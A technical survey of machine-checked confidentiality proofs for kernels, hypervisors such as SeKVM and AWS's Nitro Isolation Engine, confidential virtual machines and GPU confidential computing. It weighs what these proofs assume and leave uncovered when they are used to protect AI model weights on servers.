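Suppose the owner of the weights creates a secrecy tag w and leaves the integrity sets empty. The weights and the inference program carry w, a small output program owns w, and the network has no tags. The network can send prompts to the inference program, but the inference program can't send anything directly to the network, because {w} is not a subset of the empty set. It can send data to the output program, which can pass them on to the network. This is the policy with an intermediary from the first section. The large inference program no longer has to be trusted to control where it sends data, but the output program still has to check whether an answer is safe to release.

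NiStar's design follows an older kernel, HiStar, but closes several of its channels. In HiStar, a thread with write access to an object's container could delete the object, even without write access to the object itself. Another thread with permission to read the object could notice that it was gone. NiStar requires write access to both. Some objects may therefore become impossible for ordinary threads to delete, and NiStar leaves that problem to programs outside the kernel. HiStar also gave its top-level container an unlimited memory quota, so threads could signal to each other by using up the memory. NiStar sets this quota to the number of pages that exist.

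NiStar needed a new scheduler design. It divides time into a fixed number of slots, and threads with the right permissions can write the name of a thread into a slot. When the slot comes up, the scheduler runs the named thread only if that thread may read the slot, and otherwise leaves the processor idle. This is more flexible than seL4's fixed schedule, and information still cannot flow from threads to the scheduler. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues also tested a scheduler that takes turns among all threads. One process repeatedly started and killed 30 child processes while another counted the slots between its own turns. The gaps varied with the number of children under this scheduler but stayed constant under NiStar's.

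Nickel also found a counterexample for each covert channel that the researchers deliberately added to NiStar's specification. In ARINC 653, it reproduced three channels that other researchers had discovered. These channels came from a missing permission check, identifiers that all partitions shared, and error codes that revealed too much. The proof passed once the specification no longer contained the channels.

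The result for NiKOS, which copies the interface of mCertiKOS, needs more care because the policy lets information flow from every process to the scheduler and from the scheduler to every process. A process p2 can run only after the scheduler has switched to it, so the policy allows information about whatever another process, p1, did earlier to reach p2 through the scheduler. The definition of noninterference then compares each run with itself, as it does on the busy weight server in the first section.

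Here the unwinding conditions are stronger than the definition. Local respect forbids p1 from changing what p2 can see until the scheduler switches. What the switch may reveal depends on how much the relation lets the scheduler see. For NiKOS, the theorem alone guarantees very little, so an evaluator should also read the 56 lines that define the relation.

### CertiKOS and Komodo with a solver

Hyperkernel's verifier, which Nickel extends, can't check assembly code, such as the instructions that save and restore registers when the kernel switches processes. Code of this kind in mCertiKOS had leaked an address through the register CR2. Nelson and colleagues spent a year trying to extend the older tools to small monitors before they built Serval on the language Rosette. A developer writes an ordinary interpreter for a processor's instructions, and Rosette turns it into a verifier by running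 it on symbolic values. The RISC-V verifier has 1,036 lines and checks the compiled binary, so developers can use a standard C compiler without having to trust it.

Symbolic evaluation of machine code can easily produce too many cases to check. After a branch, the address of the next instruction may be an expression such as "4 if X < 0, otherwise 2". A naive verifier treats every instruction in the program as a possible next one. Serval splits the expression and follows each address separately. Without this and similar optimisations, neither monitor's correctness proof finished within two hours.

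| | CertiKOS port | Komodo port |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of C and assembly | 1,988 | 2,310 |
| Lines of functional specification | 124 | 445 |
| Time to prove correctness | 92–138 seconds | 275–309 seconds |
| Time to prove security and other general properties | 33 seconds | 477 seconds |

The ports differ from the originals in design as well as processor. Nelson and colleagues closed two gaps in CertiKOS. They moved the unverified loading of program files out of the kernel, and they let a parent process choose its child's ID from the parent's own range, so the ID need not reveal the number of earlier children. Their port also gives each process one continuous region of memory that the processor guards directly, instead of page tables that the kernel manages.

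The Komodo port is based on the early C prototype, not the verified assembly code, so it lacks attestation and can't give a running enclave more memory. An owner of model weights could not use it to find out remotely which software was about to receive the key.

The confidentiality claims also changed. Both original theorems treat a long stretch of execution as one step. Serval can't express such a stretch because it can contain any number of calls. For CertiKOS, Nelson and colleagues instead proved the three properties of single steps that the original proof relies on. Those properties imply the original claim by induction, but the solver does not check the induction. Nelson and colleagues also proved Nickel's conditions for both ports.

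In their later comparison of such specifications, Nelson and colleagues classify the original theorems as output consistency plus ordinary step consistency. The ports have output consistency, *weak* step consistency and local respect. Neither set implies the other. The ports' version is weaker because what an observer sees after a step may also depend on what the acting domain could see, but stronger because an action must have no visible effect on a domain to which the actor is not allowed to send information. The second condition rules out the call that overwrites an enclave's memory with zeros, which Komodo's original theorem would have allowed.

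The ports also write permitted releases into an intransitive policy, where a reader can find them. CertiKOS left such releases outside its theorem for new children, and Komodo added axioms for them. Writing the releases into the policy revealed the leak through child IDs. Nelson and colleagues do not claim that their new specification of Komodo is better overall. They compared it with the original using small test cases and warn that the original may exclude some bugs that theirs permits.

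Serval was also useful for systems without a complete proof. The researchers wrote a specification of Keystone, an enclave monitor for RISC-V that was still in development, and proved that under this specification no enclave can influence another's state. When they compared the specification with the code by hand, they found that Keystone violated this property by letting an enclave create further enclaves inside itself. Keystone's developers removed the feature.

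### What the solver-based proofs assume

| | Hyperkernel | Nickel's kernels | Serval's ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the code that the proof covers | LLVM | LLVM | binary |
| Assembly that saves registers | trusted | trusted | verified |
| Start-up code | tested | trusted | verified |
| Processors | one | one | one |
| Noninterference | no | yes | yes |

All three projects trust the solver's result that no counterexample exists, and none has a small core like Isabelle/HOL's to check each step. Nelson and colleagues reran the Hyperkernel proofs with the first version of the Z3 solver from each month since January 2016, and no version found a counterexample. This makes it less likely that a solver bug hid one, but all the versions could share the same bug.

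The symbolic evaluator turns code into formulas. If it misrepresents an instruction, the solver's proof describes a machine that behaves differently from the real one. Nickel's checker has 3,564 lines of C++ and Python. Serval's framework and RISC-V interpreter total only 2,280 lines, but they depend on Rosette. The interpreter can also run ordinary programs, so its developers could test it with the test suites that processor designers use.

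Hyperkernel checks its invariant once while starting, and stops if the check fails. The check covers only that start of that machine, so it is not a proof. Gordon et al. (2025) used Verus, a solver-based verifier for Rust programs, to prove a key property of a bootloader that serves as a root of trust, so solvers may be able to help close this gap.

Hyperkernel confines DMA by devices to certain memory regions and relies on the hardware to enforce this. Its proof assumes that the kernel could read any value from these regions, which protects the kernel from a misbehaving device. This assumption doesn't protect weights that pass through the regions on their way to a GPU. NiStar runs with all interrupts off except the timer's, as seL4 does under its confidentiality theorem. The Serval ports leave DMA attacks out of scope because RISC-V had no IOMMU at the time.

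While developing Serval, Nelson and colleagues found that their processor let any program read its performance counters, which allowed information to pass between programs. Their monitors now save and restore the counters at every switch. None of the proofs covers timing. Nelson and colleagues point out that their processor was not susceptible to the attacks on processor internals then in the news because it executes instructions in order. Most server processors, however, execute instructions out of order.

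### Solver-based kernels since 2025

*Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a Rust microkernel verified with Verus. The kernel has about 6,000 lines of executable code, and Verus checks the proof in less than 20 seconds on a laptop. Verus is less automatic than Hyperkernel's verifier, and the developers wrote 3.32 lines of proof for each line of code. In return, the kernel can use linked lists and other structures that Hyperkernel had to avoid or leave unverified. Chen and colleagues say it supports strict isolation between programs of different importance. Anyone who wants to keep weights on such a kernel would need to check whether this isolation covers what programs can learn from system calls, since Hyperkernel's did not.

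Other researchers are trying to automate the writing of specifications. *BODHI* (2026) tries to infer what each system call should do, and uses Hyperkernel as a test case because its push-button method needs no manual proof once a correct specification exists. Developers would still have to write the information-flow policy themselves, since a correct specification can describe a call that leaks information.

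Finite interfaces may also become less important. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof, written by AI agents, that applies a logic for concurrent programs to xv6, the system that Hyperkernel's developers had to redesign for Z3. If AI agents can write the proofs that used to require experts, developers will have less reason to remove loops from a kernel just so that a solver can verify it. They would still have to remove covert channels, because no proof method can make an interface that leaks information satisfy noninterference.

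## Has confidentiality been proved for multicore servers and hypervisors?

The kernels and monitors in the previous sections run on a single processor core. Servers have many more. Amazon's Graviton5 cloud server processor, for example, has 192. Two hypervisors for multicore Arm machines now have machine-checked confidentiality proofs, though neither proof covers everything a server holding model weights needs. The first is SeKVM, a version of Linux's hypervisor KVM that a group at Columbia University verified in 2021. The second is the Nitro Isolation Engine, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered to all customers of its Graviton5 machines since June 2026.

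*A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) notes that earlier projects had not proved this. The proof of information-flow security for HASPOC, a multicore hypervisor, covered only a high-level model of its design. A project on Microsoft's Hyper-V verified about a fifth of the hypervisor but did not prove any security property of the whole. The Yale group extended CertiKOS to a multicore kernel that can host a virtual machine and proved it functionally correct, but did not prove that it protects one virtual machine's data from another.

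### What a second core adds

With one core, a proof can usually treat a kernel call as a single step, because nothing else runs until the call returns. With two cores, the steps of two calls can interleave in any way. If each call has ten steps, there are 184,756 possible orders, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

Locks make this manageable. If the kernel touches shared data only while holding the lock for that data, kernel code on other cores can't interfere partway through, and the proof can again treat everything done under the lock as one step.

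But this shortcut can hide a leak. A hypervisor keeps a page table for each virtual machine, which translates the addresses the machine uses as physical addresses into real ones. Suppose the hypervisor wants to give page 7 to a client's virtual machine, but a bug makes it first enter page 8, which holds another machine's weights, and then correct the entry to 7. It holds the lock on the table throughout. Li and colleagues show that earlier refinement methods would accept such code, because the table is correct when the lock is released. But the processor's memory management unit, which reads the table whenever a program uses an address, does not check software locks. If the client's machine is also running on a second core, it can read page 8 before the correction. The kernel in the CertiKOS section that briefly raised its message counter had the same kind of flaw.

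The other complication is *relaxed memory ordering*. Processors reorder memory operations to save time, and on Arm a core may see another core's two writes in the wrong order. Suppose the hypervisor on core 0 overwrites a page of old weights with zeros and then marks the page as free. Core 1 may see the mark before the zeros and give the page to another virtual machine with some of the weights still readable. This can happen even though the program writes the zeros first, unless the programmer adds a *barrier*, an instruction that restricts reordering. Many proofs about concurrent code assume *sequential consistency*, which means that all cores see all memory operations in one common order that respects the order of each program. Their conclusions may not hold on a real Arm processor.

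### A small core beneath Linux

KVM is part of Linux, and together they have more than two million lines of code. To avoid having to verify all of it, Li and colleagues divided the system into a small core, KCore, and a large remainder, KServ, which contains the host's Linux and most of KVM. KCore runs at the processor's highest privilege level for hypervisors, and KServ runs one level below. The proof assumes that an attacker controls KServ and every virtual machine except the one being protected.

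KCore has 3,800 lines of code, 400 of them assembly, plus about 10,000 lines from HACL*, a cryptographic library that other researchers had verified. KServ does the complicated work of scheduling, choosing which memory to allocate and running device drivers, but it has to call KCore for any operation that touches a virtual machine's data.

For example, a virtual machine that is loading weights may use an address that has no physical memory assigned to it yet. The processor then switches to KCore, which saves the machine's registers in its own memory and lets KServ choose a free page. KCore checks that the page has no other owner and that no device outside the virtual machine can access it. It removes the page from KServ's page table, adds it to the virtual machine's, and resumes the machine. When the machine gives up the page, KCore fills it with zeros before KServ can use it again.

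KCore also controls the IOMMU, so a device that belongs to KServ or to another virtual machine can't read the weights by DMA. KCore encrypts a running virtual machine's data before KServ can take a snapshot of it or move it to another server. But disk and network traffic passes through KServ, so a virtual machine has to encrypt that traffic itself. This suits a weight server fairly well, because the weights would arrive from storage encrypted and the software inside the virtual machine would decrypt them in memory that the host's Linux can't read.

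### How the proof handles other cores

The proof's model of the machine includes a log of everything the cores do to shared data. In the parts of the proof that deal with a single core, an *event oracle* supplies whatever the other cores have added to the log in the meantime. The proof assumes little about the oracle beyond the rules that the other cores must follow, such as respecting locks, so the result holds for every interleaving of the cores' operations.

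Li and colleagues introduced *transparent trace refinement* to catch leaks like the one through page 8. For each locked stretch of code, they list what someone who ignores the lock could observe, and merge identical neighbouring observations. The implementation's list must be a sublist of the specification's. In the example, the correct code produces the list "no entry, page 7", and the faulty code produces "no entry, page 8, page 7". The faulty code fails because the specification's list has only two entries.

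This rule also lets the proof go back to using single steps. If a stretch has at most two different observations, anyone who looks during it sees the state either before or after it, so the proof can treat the stretch as one step without hiding anything. Li and colleagues used this to verify page tables that several cores share, which they say nobody had done before.

The confidentiality theorem builds on the method for mCertiKOS. The principals are the virtual machines and KServ, and each one's view contains its own registers and memory and some information about them. The three parts of the mCertiKOS proof cover steps on a single core. Li and colleagues add a fourth part for the other cores, which shows that if these act in two states that look the same to a principal, the resulting states also look the same to that principal. They conclude from the four parts that changing one virtual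 machine's private data doesn't affect what KServ or another virtual machine can see. They first prove this for KCore's interface, then carry the result down through 34 layers to the code.

### The permitted releases

Strict noninterference would forbid even encrypted network traffic, because the ciphertext depends on the data inside the virtual machine. Two different sets of weights would produce different ciphertexts in the page that the machine shares with KServ, so KServ could tell the two states apart.

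Li and colleagues handle this with *data oracles*. When KServ reads something that a virtual machine has released on purpose, the model replaces the real value with the next number from a sequence that depends only on KServ's own view. KServ therefore reads the same number in both runs, whatever the machine wrote. The proof allows a virtual machine three kinds of release:

- the contents of pages that it explicitly shares with KServ, until it withdraws permission
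- values that pass through its registers when it uses an emulated device
- requests to change the power state of its virtual processors.

Komodo treats an enclave's writes to insecure pages in a similar way, and it has the same weakness. The oracle replaces the contents of a shared page whether they are encrypted answers or plaintext weights. Li and colleagues state the corresponding assumption that a virtual machine doesn't reveal its own private data, on purpose or by accident. The theorem therefore doesn't protect that data if an attacker takes over the software inside the virtual machine. For a weight server, the theorem would protect the virtual machine that holds the weights from a compromised host.

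The theorem also does not cover side channels. KServ schedules the virtual machines, and the proof assumes the schedule is unrelated to anyone's secrets. A real host could still measure how long a virtual machine takes to answer a prompt.

### Bugs that refinement had missed

Li and colleagues found five serious bugs in earlier versions of SeKVM while proving its confidentiality. They write that proving the code matched its specification had not revealed most of them, because the specification was insecure too.

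One bug could occur when KCore was giving a page to a virtual machine on one core while handling a page fault for KServ on another. The second core checked who owned the page before the transfer was complete, and gave KServ access as well. The researchers fixed this by holding a lock until the transfer finished.

Another bug involved *huge pages*, which are 2 MB instead of the usual 4 KB and speed up programs that use a lot of memory. A huge page takes up the space of 512 ordinary pages, but KCore checked the ownership of only the first. A weight server would almost certainly use huge pages, so a host could have kept access to a large share of the weights.

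Two of the other bugs concerned devices. In one, KServ's devices could access memory that KCore had already assigned to a virtual machine. In the other, KServ could change a device's access to memory after a virtual machine had started. Both bugs could occur even if the code that managed the virtual machine's own page table was correct. The fifth bug threatened integrity by letting KServ replace a page that a virtual machine was already using.

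### From a simple memory model to real Arm hardware

The first SeKVM proof assumes sequentially consistent memory. Li and colleagues justify this by pointing to KCore's locks, which come from Linux and contain barriers. These keep memory operations from moving out of a critical section, so KCore's own code behaves as if memory were sequentially consistent.

This argument is weaker for page tables, because the memory management unit reads them without taking a lock. Processors also keep recent table entries in a small cache called the *TLB*. If the hypervisor takes a page away from a virtual machine but an old entry remains in the TLB, the virtual machine can still read the page. *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a more detailed hardware model for the hypervisor's lowest layers, which configure the memory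 hardware. The higher layers can use a simpler model because they reach the hardware only through the lower ones.

Later in 2021, the Columbia group addressed relaxed ordering with a framework named VRM, a set of conditions on how a program synchronises its cores and uses memory. Researchers can prove most of a program's properties under sequential consistency, and if the program meets the conditions, the proofs also hold on Arm's relaxed memory. The conditions allow for the memory management unit's unlocked reads. The group applied VRM to several versions of its modified KVM.

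The original proof also assumes that the compiler, Coq and the machine model are correct, and that nobody has compromised the system before KCore stores its keys. It covers KCore's C code and its assembly code, but no machine-checked proof connects the two, because there was no verified compiler for multicore Arm code. The researchers also did not link their proof to HACL*'s proofs, which are written in another language, F*.

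### The price in speed

Li and colleagues measured SeKVM on an Arm server with eight cores and 16 GB of memory. The table shows how many processor cycles basic operations took.

| Operation | KVM | SeKVM | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the hypervisor and back | 2,896 | 3,720 | 28% |
| Use a device emulated in the kernel | 3,831 | 4,864 | 27% |
| Use a device emulated by a user program | 9,288 | 10,903 | 17% |
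| Send an interrupt to another virtual processor | 8,816 | 10,699 | 21% |

Ordinary programs perform these operations only occasionally, so they slowed down much less. In most of the tests, which included a web server and two databases, SeKVM performed about as well as unmodified KVM and was less than 10% slower than running directly on the hardware. The worst case was sending large amounts of data over the network, because the virtual machine had to call KCore to share the memory for each packet. Receiving data did not have this problem. A weight server receives hundreds of gigabytes when it loads a large model but sends short answers, so it would mostly avoid this slowdown.

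The researchers also measured how much a hypervisor slows down without the features that make a proof hard. When they limited each virtual machine to one core and turned off huge pages and the fast path for network traffic, many tests ran more than four times slower than on SeKVM.

SeKVM is a research system based on Linux 4.18, released in 2018. Researchers have since reused parts of its verified core in a framework that protects the Linux kernel, and they proved that framework functionally correct. AWS was the first to offer paying customers a hypervisor with a proof comparable to SeKVM's.

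### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS's hypervisor used to combine the code that enforces isolation with device drivers, business logic and features specific to the company's cloud. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, this combination made a proof very difficult. AWS therefore moved the enforcement into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, written in the programming language Rust. Its design follows the idea of a separation kernel, which Rushby introduced in 1981. The older Nitro Hypervisor still determines which virtual machines to create, where to put them and when to run them, but it has lost its privileges. It must send the engine a request for any operation that touches a customer's virtual machine, and the engine checks each request.

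This is the same division as between KServ and KCore. Mulligan's message to programming-language researchers, *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025), lists SeKVM, seL4 and CertiKOS among the project's inspirations. AWS designed its engine for verification from the start, whereas the Columbia group had to split up an existing hypervisor. Like KCore, the engine controls the page tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach. It also controls access to the virtual machines' registers and devices, according to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*.

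The engine is always on for machines with Graviton5 processors, so customers don't have to enable it. It could be used far more widely than the research systems. InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta alone has agreed to use tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for its AI agents.

### From Rust to noninterference

The AWS team wrote the engine in a subset of Rust that leaves out features such as dynamic dispatch, in which a program chooses at run time which version of a function to call. They call this subset μRust and defined its meaning in Isabelle/HOL. Each function has a contract, which lists what must be true before the function runs and what will be true afterwards. The proofs show that if a function starts in a state its contract permits, it always finishes without a run-time error and leaves the system as the contract describes.

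One contract covers the case where a guest's virtual processor calls the engine to turn itself on. The processor must already be on to make the call, so the contract requires the engine to return the error "AlreadyOn" and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Leaving the rest unchanged also matters for confidentiality, because a change elsewhere could carry a signal, like the error codes in the Nickel example.

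For the confidentiality proof, the team wrote a more abstract specification in which each *hypercall*, a request to the engine, is a single step, and connected it to the contracts with a refinement proof. The theorem again compares two states before and after a single step. In an abstract for the 2026 conference on interactive theorem proving (ITP), Chong, Dockins and colleagues call the observer "expansive" and say the result holds "up to permitted declassification flows". They prove integrity separately, meaning that operations on one virtual machine do not change the private state of the others.

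The strength of this theorem depends on how it defines what the observer can see and which releases the proof permits. SeKVM's proof explicitly lists three permitted releases, and a model's owner would want an equally explicit list from AWS before relying on the theorem.

The models and proofs had about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and have since grown to about 330,000. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that an ordinary laptop checked them in half an hour when they were a quarter of a million lines long.

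### What the proof covered in mid-2026

In a message of December 2025, Mulligan says that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations". The later accounts are more cautious. Saidi says the proof covers only the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues give the most detailed list, which the table summarises.

| Function | What it does | Proof |
|---|---|---|
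| Core management of virtual machines | creates, runs and removes them | covered |
| Power management for guests | turns virtual processors on and off | covered |
| Utility hypercalls | various smaller services | several covered |
| Data, instruction and asynchronous aborts | handles failed memory accesses and hardware errors | partly covered |
| PCI device management | connects devices to virtual machines | still to come |
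| Virtual interrupt controller | delivers interrupts to virtual machines | still to come |

A noninterference theorem relies on invariants, such as "no page belongs to two virtual machines", that every operation must preserve. If even one unverified operation breaks an invariant, the conclusions about the verified operations may no longer hold. Saidi therefore promises isolation only "for any sequence of events covered by the verification".

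For a weight server, the most important gap is PCI, the standard by which GPUs and network cards connect to a computer. The proof does not yet cover the code that will decide which virtual machine gets a GPU and which memory that GPU can reach. This is a concern because two of SeKVM's five bugs were in the same kind of code. The proof does not cover interrupts either. The seL4 theorem requires them to be switched off, but a cloud provider cannot realistically ask its customers to do that.

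The proof also applies to fewer machines than the name Nitro might suggest. Nitro is a family of chips, cards and software, and the verified engine came out on machines with Graviton5 processors. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, gave "enhanced security through Nitro" as a reason to run Nvidia GPUs on AWS (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*), but a customer who rents a GPU should ask whether that machine runs the verified engine.

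### Does the Nitro proof cover concurrency?

On a processor with 192 cores, many hypercalls can run at the same time. The specification treats each hypercall as a single step, which is safe only if nothing else can observe or disturb the engine partway through the call.

AWS has proved an important part of this. Mulligan reports that the team verified the engine's locks and barriers with Iris, a logic for concurrent programs, and Verus, the Rust verification tool also used for Atmosphere. These barriers make several cores wait for each other at the same point, and are different from the barriers that restrict memory reordering. In *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, Parno (2026), who was one of Komodo's developers, also describes the use of Verus for key parts of the engine.

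Correct locks keep the engine's code on one core from interfering with its code on another, but the memory management unit can still read a half-finished page table, as in the example with page 8. The engine's proof therefore needs an argument, such as transparent trace refinement, that the intermediate states of a call reveal nothing. Amazon Science's article on the engine mentions reasoning about concurrent code as a subject for future posts. Until AWS explains its argument and outsiders check it, SeKVM has the better documented proof for several cores, though the Nitro engine is the more practical system.

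Using three tools also means someone has to ensure that what Iris and Verus prove about a lock matches what the Isabelle proof assumes about it. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes the general approach as proving each module independently and then composing the results.

### What customers have to trust

The proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. It depends more on the compiler than the seL4 proofs do on platforms where a tool checks the finished binary. It also assumes that the team's description of the Graviton5 processor matches the real chip. The team tests this kind of agreement by generating programs from its specifications and comparing the behaviour, which can reveal mistakes but can't rule them out. AWS sets out the other assumptions in a white paper.

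The noninterference theorem again doesn't cover timing. AWS deals with part of this problem by keeping customers apart on the chip. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, its cloud is designed so that customers' virtual machines never share the L1 and L2 caches, which are the closest to a core, or run threads on the same core complex. This removes the timing channels that another customer's virtual machine could use most easily. The theorem doesn't depend on this rule for assigning cores. Any larger cache or memory connection that the cores still share would need its own protection.

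Customers also have to take more on trust than with seL4, whose code and proofs are public. AWS has published AutoCorrode, the library it built for proofs about Rust. PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) announced a tutorial with exercises from the project, including one on confidentiality. Saidi writes that the company plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Inspection would be especially useful for the list of permitted releases, because no proof assistant can be used to check whether that list is acceptable.

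### Proofs for confidential virtual machines

SeKVM and the Nitro engine protect a virtual machine with software that has more privileges than the rest of the hypervisor. A *confidential virtual machine* relies on the processor for more of this protection. The hardware encrypts the machine's memory or blocks the hypervisor from accessing it, and often does both. This design still needs some trusted software, and researchers have verified several examples.

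Protected virtual machines in the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture are called *realms*. The hypervisor chooses which memory a realm receives but can't read it afterwards. Firmware named the Realm Management Monitor checks the hypervisor's requests and manages the realm's page tables, much as KCore does. In 2022, researchers from Columbia and Arm, including members of the SeKVM group, verified an early version of this firmware in Coq. Their proof covers C and assembly code that runs on several cores. It was harder than the SeKVM proof because the firmware locks small parts of a page table in turn instead of the whole table, and because the hypervisor controls the memory that the tables occupy.

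A team at Arm published work in 2023 that used a proof assistant to prove security properties of the monitor's written specification. They also checked a prototype of the code with tests and a model checker, a tool that searches automatically for violations. This found many bugs in both the specification and the code, but the security proof covered only the specification, and the checks on the code were narrower than a full refinement proof. Anyone who plans to keep weights in a realm would have to find out which version of the monitor the server runs and how much it differs from the verified versions.

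VeriSMo (2024) is a *security module* for AMD processors with SEV-SNP, a feature that encrypts a virtual machine's memory and prevents the hypervisor from changing it unnoticed. A security module is a small program that runs inside the virtual machine with more privileges than the guest's operating system. It provides services that the guest would normally get from the hypervisor, such as keeping secrets and measuring which software is running. VeriSMo is working Rust code, and its developers used Verus to prove functional correctness, secure information flow, and the confidentiality and integrity of the virtual machine.

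VeriSMo faces a form of concurrency even on one core, because the hypervisor can interrupt the module between any two instructions and change parts of the hardware's state before the module resumes. The developers therefore proved some properties on a model of the machine with a hostile hypervisor, then used them in the proof of the code. The proof assumes that AMD's processor and its built-in firmware work correctly. It does not cover the guest's Linux or the inference program, although both would handle the plaintext weights.

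### seL4 on several cores

seL4 can run on several cores, but its proofs are for one, and a multicore proof is still only a preliminary idea. The multicore version uses a single lock for the whole kernel, so only one core can execute most kernel code at a time. This removes many of the interleavings that make a proof hard.

The confidentiality theorem would be especially hard to extend, because it relies on the partitions taking turns. On two cores, the client's partition could run at the same time as the one that holds the weights. The kernel's intermediate states would then be visible, and a fixed schedule would no longer isolate the two partitions. The lock would also create a timing channel, since when a program has to wait for it, the wait reveals that another core is using the kernel.

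A designer could avoid some of this by running a separate copy of seL4 on each core, with its own memory and partitions. Each copy could then come close to the single-core machine that the theorem describes. But the cores of a large server would still need to cooperate through shared memory or core-to-core interrupts, and the present theorem does not cover memory that another core can change or any interrupt except the timer's. The loss of capacity may also be unacceptable to a provider that rents out virtual machines with dozens of cores each.

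Companies that want to build a server platform on seL4 have to solve these problems as well as more basic ones, such as the start-up difficulty on Arm servers that Neutrality's Daniel Schwyn described. For now they can either run a verified kernel on one core or use all the cores with a kernel that the proofs do not cover.

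## What does a GPU host contain that these proofs do not model?

The proofs in the earlier sections describe a processor, its registers and its main memory. SeKVM's proof also covers the IOMMU, but none of the proofs includes a GPU, which is where the plaintext weights are most of the time. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the server runs. The GPU reads them for every step of every answer and never changes them. A theorem about the processor's memory therefore protects the weights mainly while they are loading.

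### From storage to GPU memory

Suppose an encrypted weight file arrives at a server with eight GPUs. Linux reads the file, and an inference program such as vLLM decrypts it in main memory. The program then requests GPU memory from NVIDIA's driver and copies the weights there. Part of the driver runs in the Linux kernel, and another part runs in the inference program's process, along with the runtime library of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) points out that NVIDIA publishes the source code only for the kernel part.

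On the GPU, hardware units called *copy engines* move the data, and several small processors run the firmware that manages everything else. The weights end up in *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so the program divides it among several, which exchange data over a fast link called NVLink. In bigger deployments, a network also carries parts of the model between racks. A feature called GPUDirect RDMA lets a network adapter read and write GPU memory without going through main memory.

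Most servers also have a *baseboard management controller*, a small separate computer for remote administration with its own memory and network connection. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), technicians who log in to the controller normally get full access to everything in the server.

| Component | Contact with the weights | Place in the seL4 proof |
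|---|---|---|
| Inference program and its libraries | decrypts them and hands them to the driver | any program, free to do anything inside its partition |
| GPU driver | copies them and arranges GPU memory | the same, but someone must verify it if its device uses DMA |
| Copy engines | move them by DMA | assumed absent or well behaved |
| GPU firmware | manages the memory that holds them | not modelled |
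| GPU memory | stores them unencrypted | not modelled |
| NVLink and the other GPUs | carry and store parts of them | not modelled |
| Network adapter with direct access | can read them from GPU memory | not modelled |
| Management controller | may reach the GPU from outside Linux | not modelled |

Much of the code this adds is closed source, so the amount is hard to estimate. The interface between the driver and the GPU's firmware gives a rough idea. Gu and colleagues found 1,588 types of command for it in NVIDIA's development kit, whereas NiStar has 46 operations and Hyperkernel about 50. Many of the commands are probably simple, and a weight server may never use most of them. But a confidentiality proof has to cover every operation or show that an attacker can't call it.

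### Accesses that the processor never makes

A GPU has its own memory management unit, which uses its own page tables to translate the addresses in GPU programs into locations in GPU memory or main memory. The driver and the firmware fill in these tables. When a GPU program reads a weight, the GPU looks up the address and fetches the data. The read involves no CPU instruction and doesn't go through the kernel's page tables or capabilities.

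For example, suppose two customers' programs share a GPU, and a driver bug adds a page of the first customer's weights to the second customer's GPU page table. The second program can then read the weights on the GPU and have a copy engine write them into its own main memory. The verified kernel may have worked correctly throughout, since it let the driver write to a device the driver was allowed to use, and the second program read only its own pages of main memory. The theorem doesn't rule out this leak because it assumes that programs can't communicate through an external device.

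An IOMMU doesn't solve this problem. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a GPU can normally reach only its own virtual machine's memory and the addresses that the hypervisor has entered into the IOMMU. This stops the GPU from writing into another virtual machine's main memory, but the GPU can still deliver the wrong data to a permitted address because the IOMMU doesn't check the data itself. A hypervisor proof also has to cover the code that configures the IOMMU, which the Nitro proof does not yet do.

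Freed memory is another example. When a virtual machine gives up a page of main memory, SeKVM's verified core fills it with zeros. The CPU can't be relied on to do this for GPU memory. According to Gu and colleagues, in the confidential mode described below, the driver writes and signs a list of fill commands, and a security processor on the GPU checks the signature and carries out the commands. A proof about the driver could show that it sent the right commands, but not that the GPU erased any weights in the page.

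A verified kernel does control one route into the GPU. The processor accesses part of the GPU's registers and memory through windows in its own address space, known as *base address registers* or BARs. Without confidential mode, a host administrator can read GPU memory through them. The kernel can refuse to map these windows for a program, as it can with any other page.

### How a GPU joins a confidential virtual machine

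*GPU confidential computing* is a mode meant to keep data from the host's operator and hypervisor. NVIDIA introduced it with the Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. It works only with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. NVIDIA has published overviews but few details. Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed the details for the H100 by recording what the driver exchanges with the GPU and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. The GPU goes through four stages before it accepts work.

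1. *Secure start.* A first security processor on the GPU checks its own firmware. The driver then supplies the firmware for the GPU's main control processor. The GPU runs this firmware only if it has a valid NVIDIA signature.
2. *Key exchange.* The driver inside the virtual machine and the control processor agree on a secret and derive all other keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys on the H100. Of these, 32 belong to the copy engines, which use separate keys for each direction and for kernel and user programs.
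3. *Firewall.* The GPU blocks the host's access to the protected part of its memory and to most of its control registers.
4. *Attestation.* The GPU signs a report with up to 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration. The signing key depends on a secret that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture. A verifier checks the signature, asks an NVIDIA service whether the certificates are still valid, and compares the measurements with a list of values from NVIDIA.

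The owner of the weights should withhold the model's decryption key until both the processor and the GPU have passed attestation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes releasing the key to the virtual machine only then.

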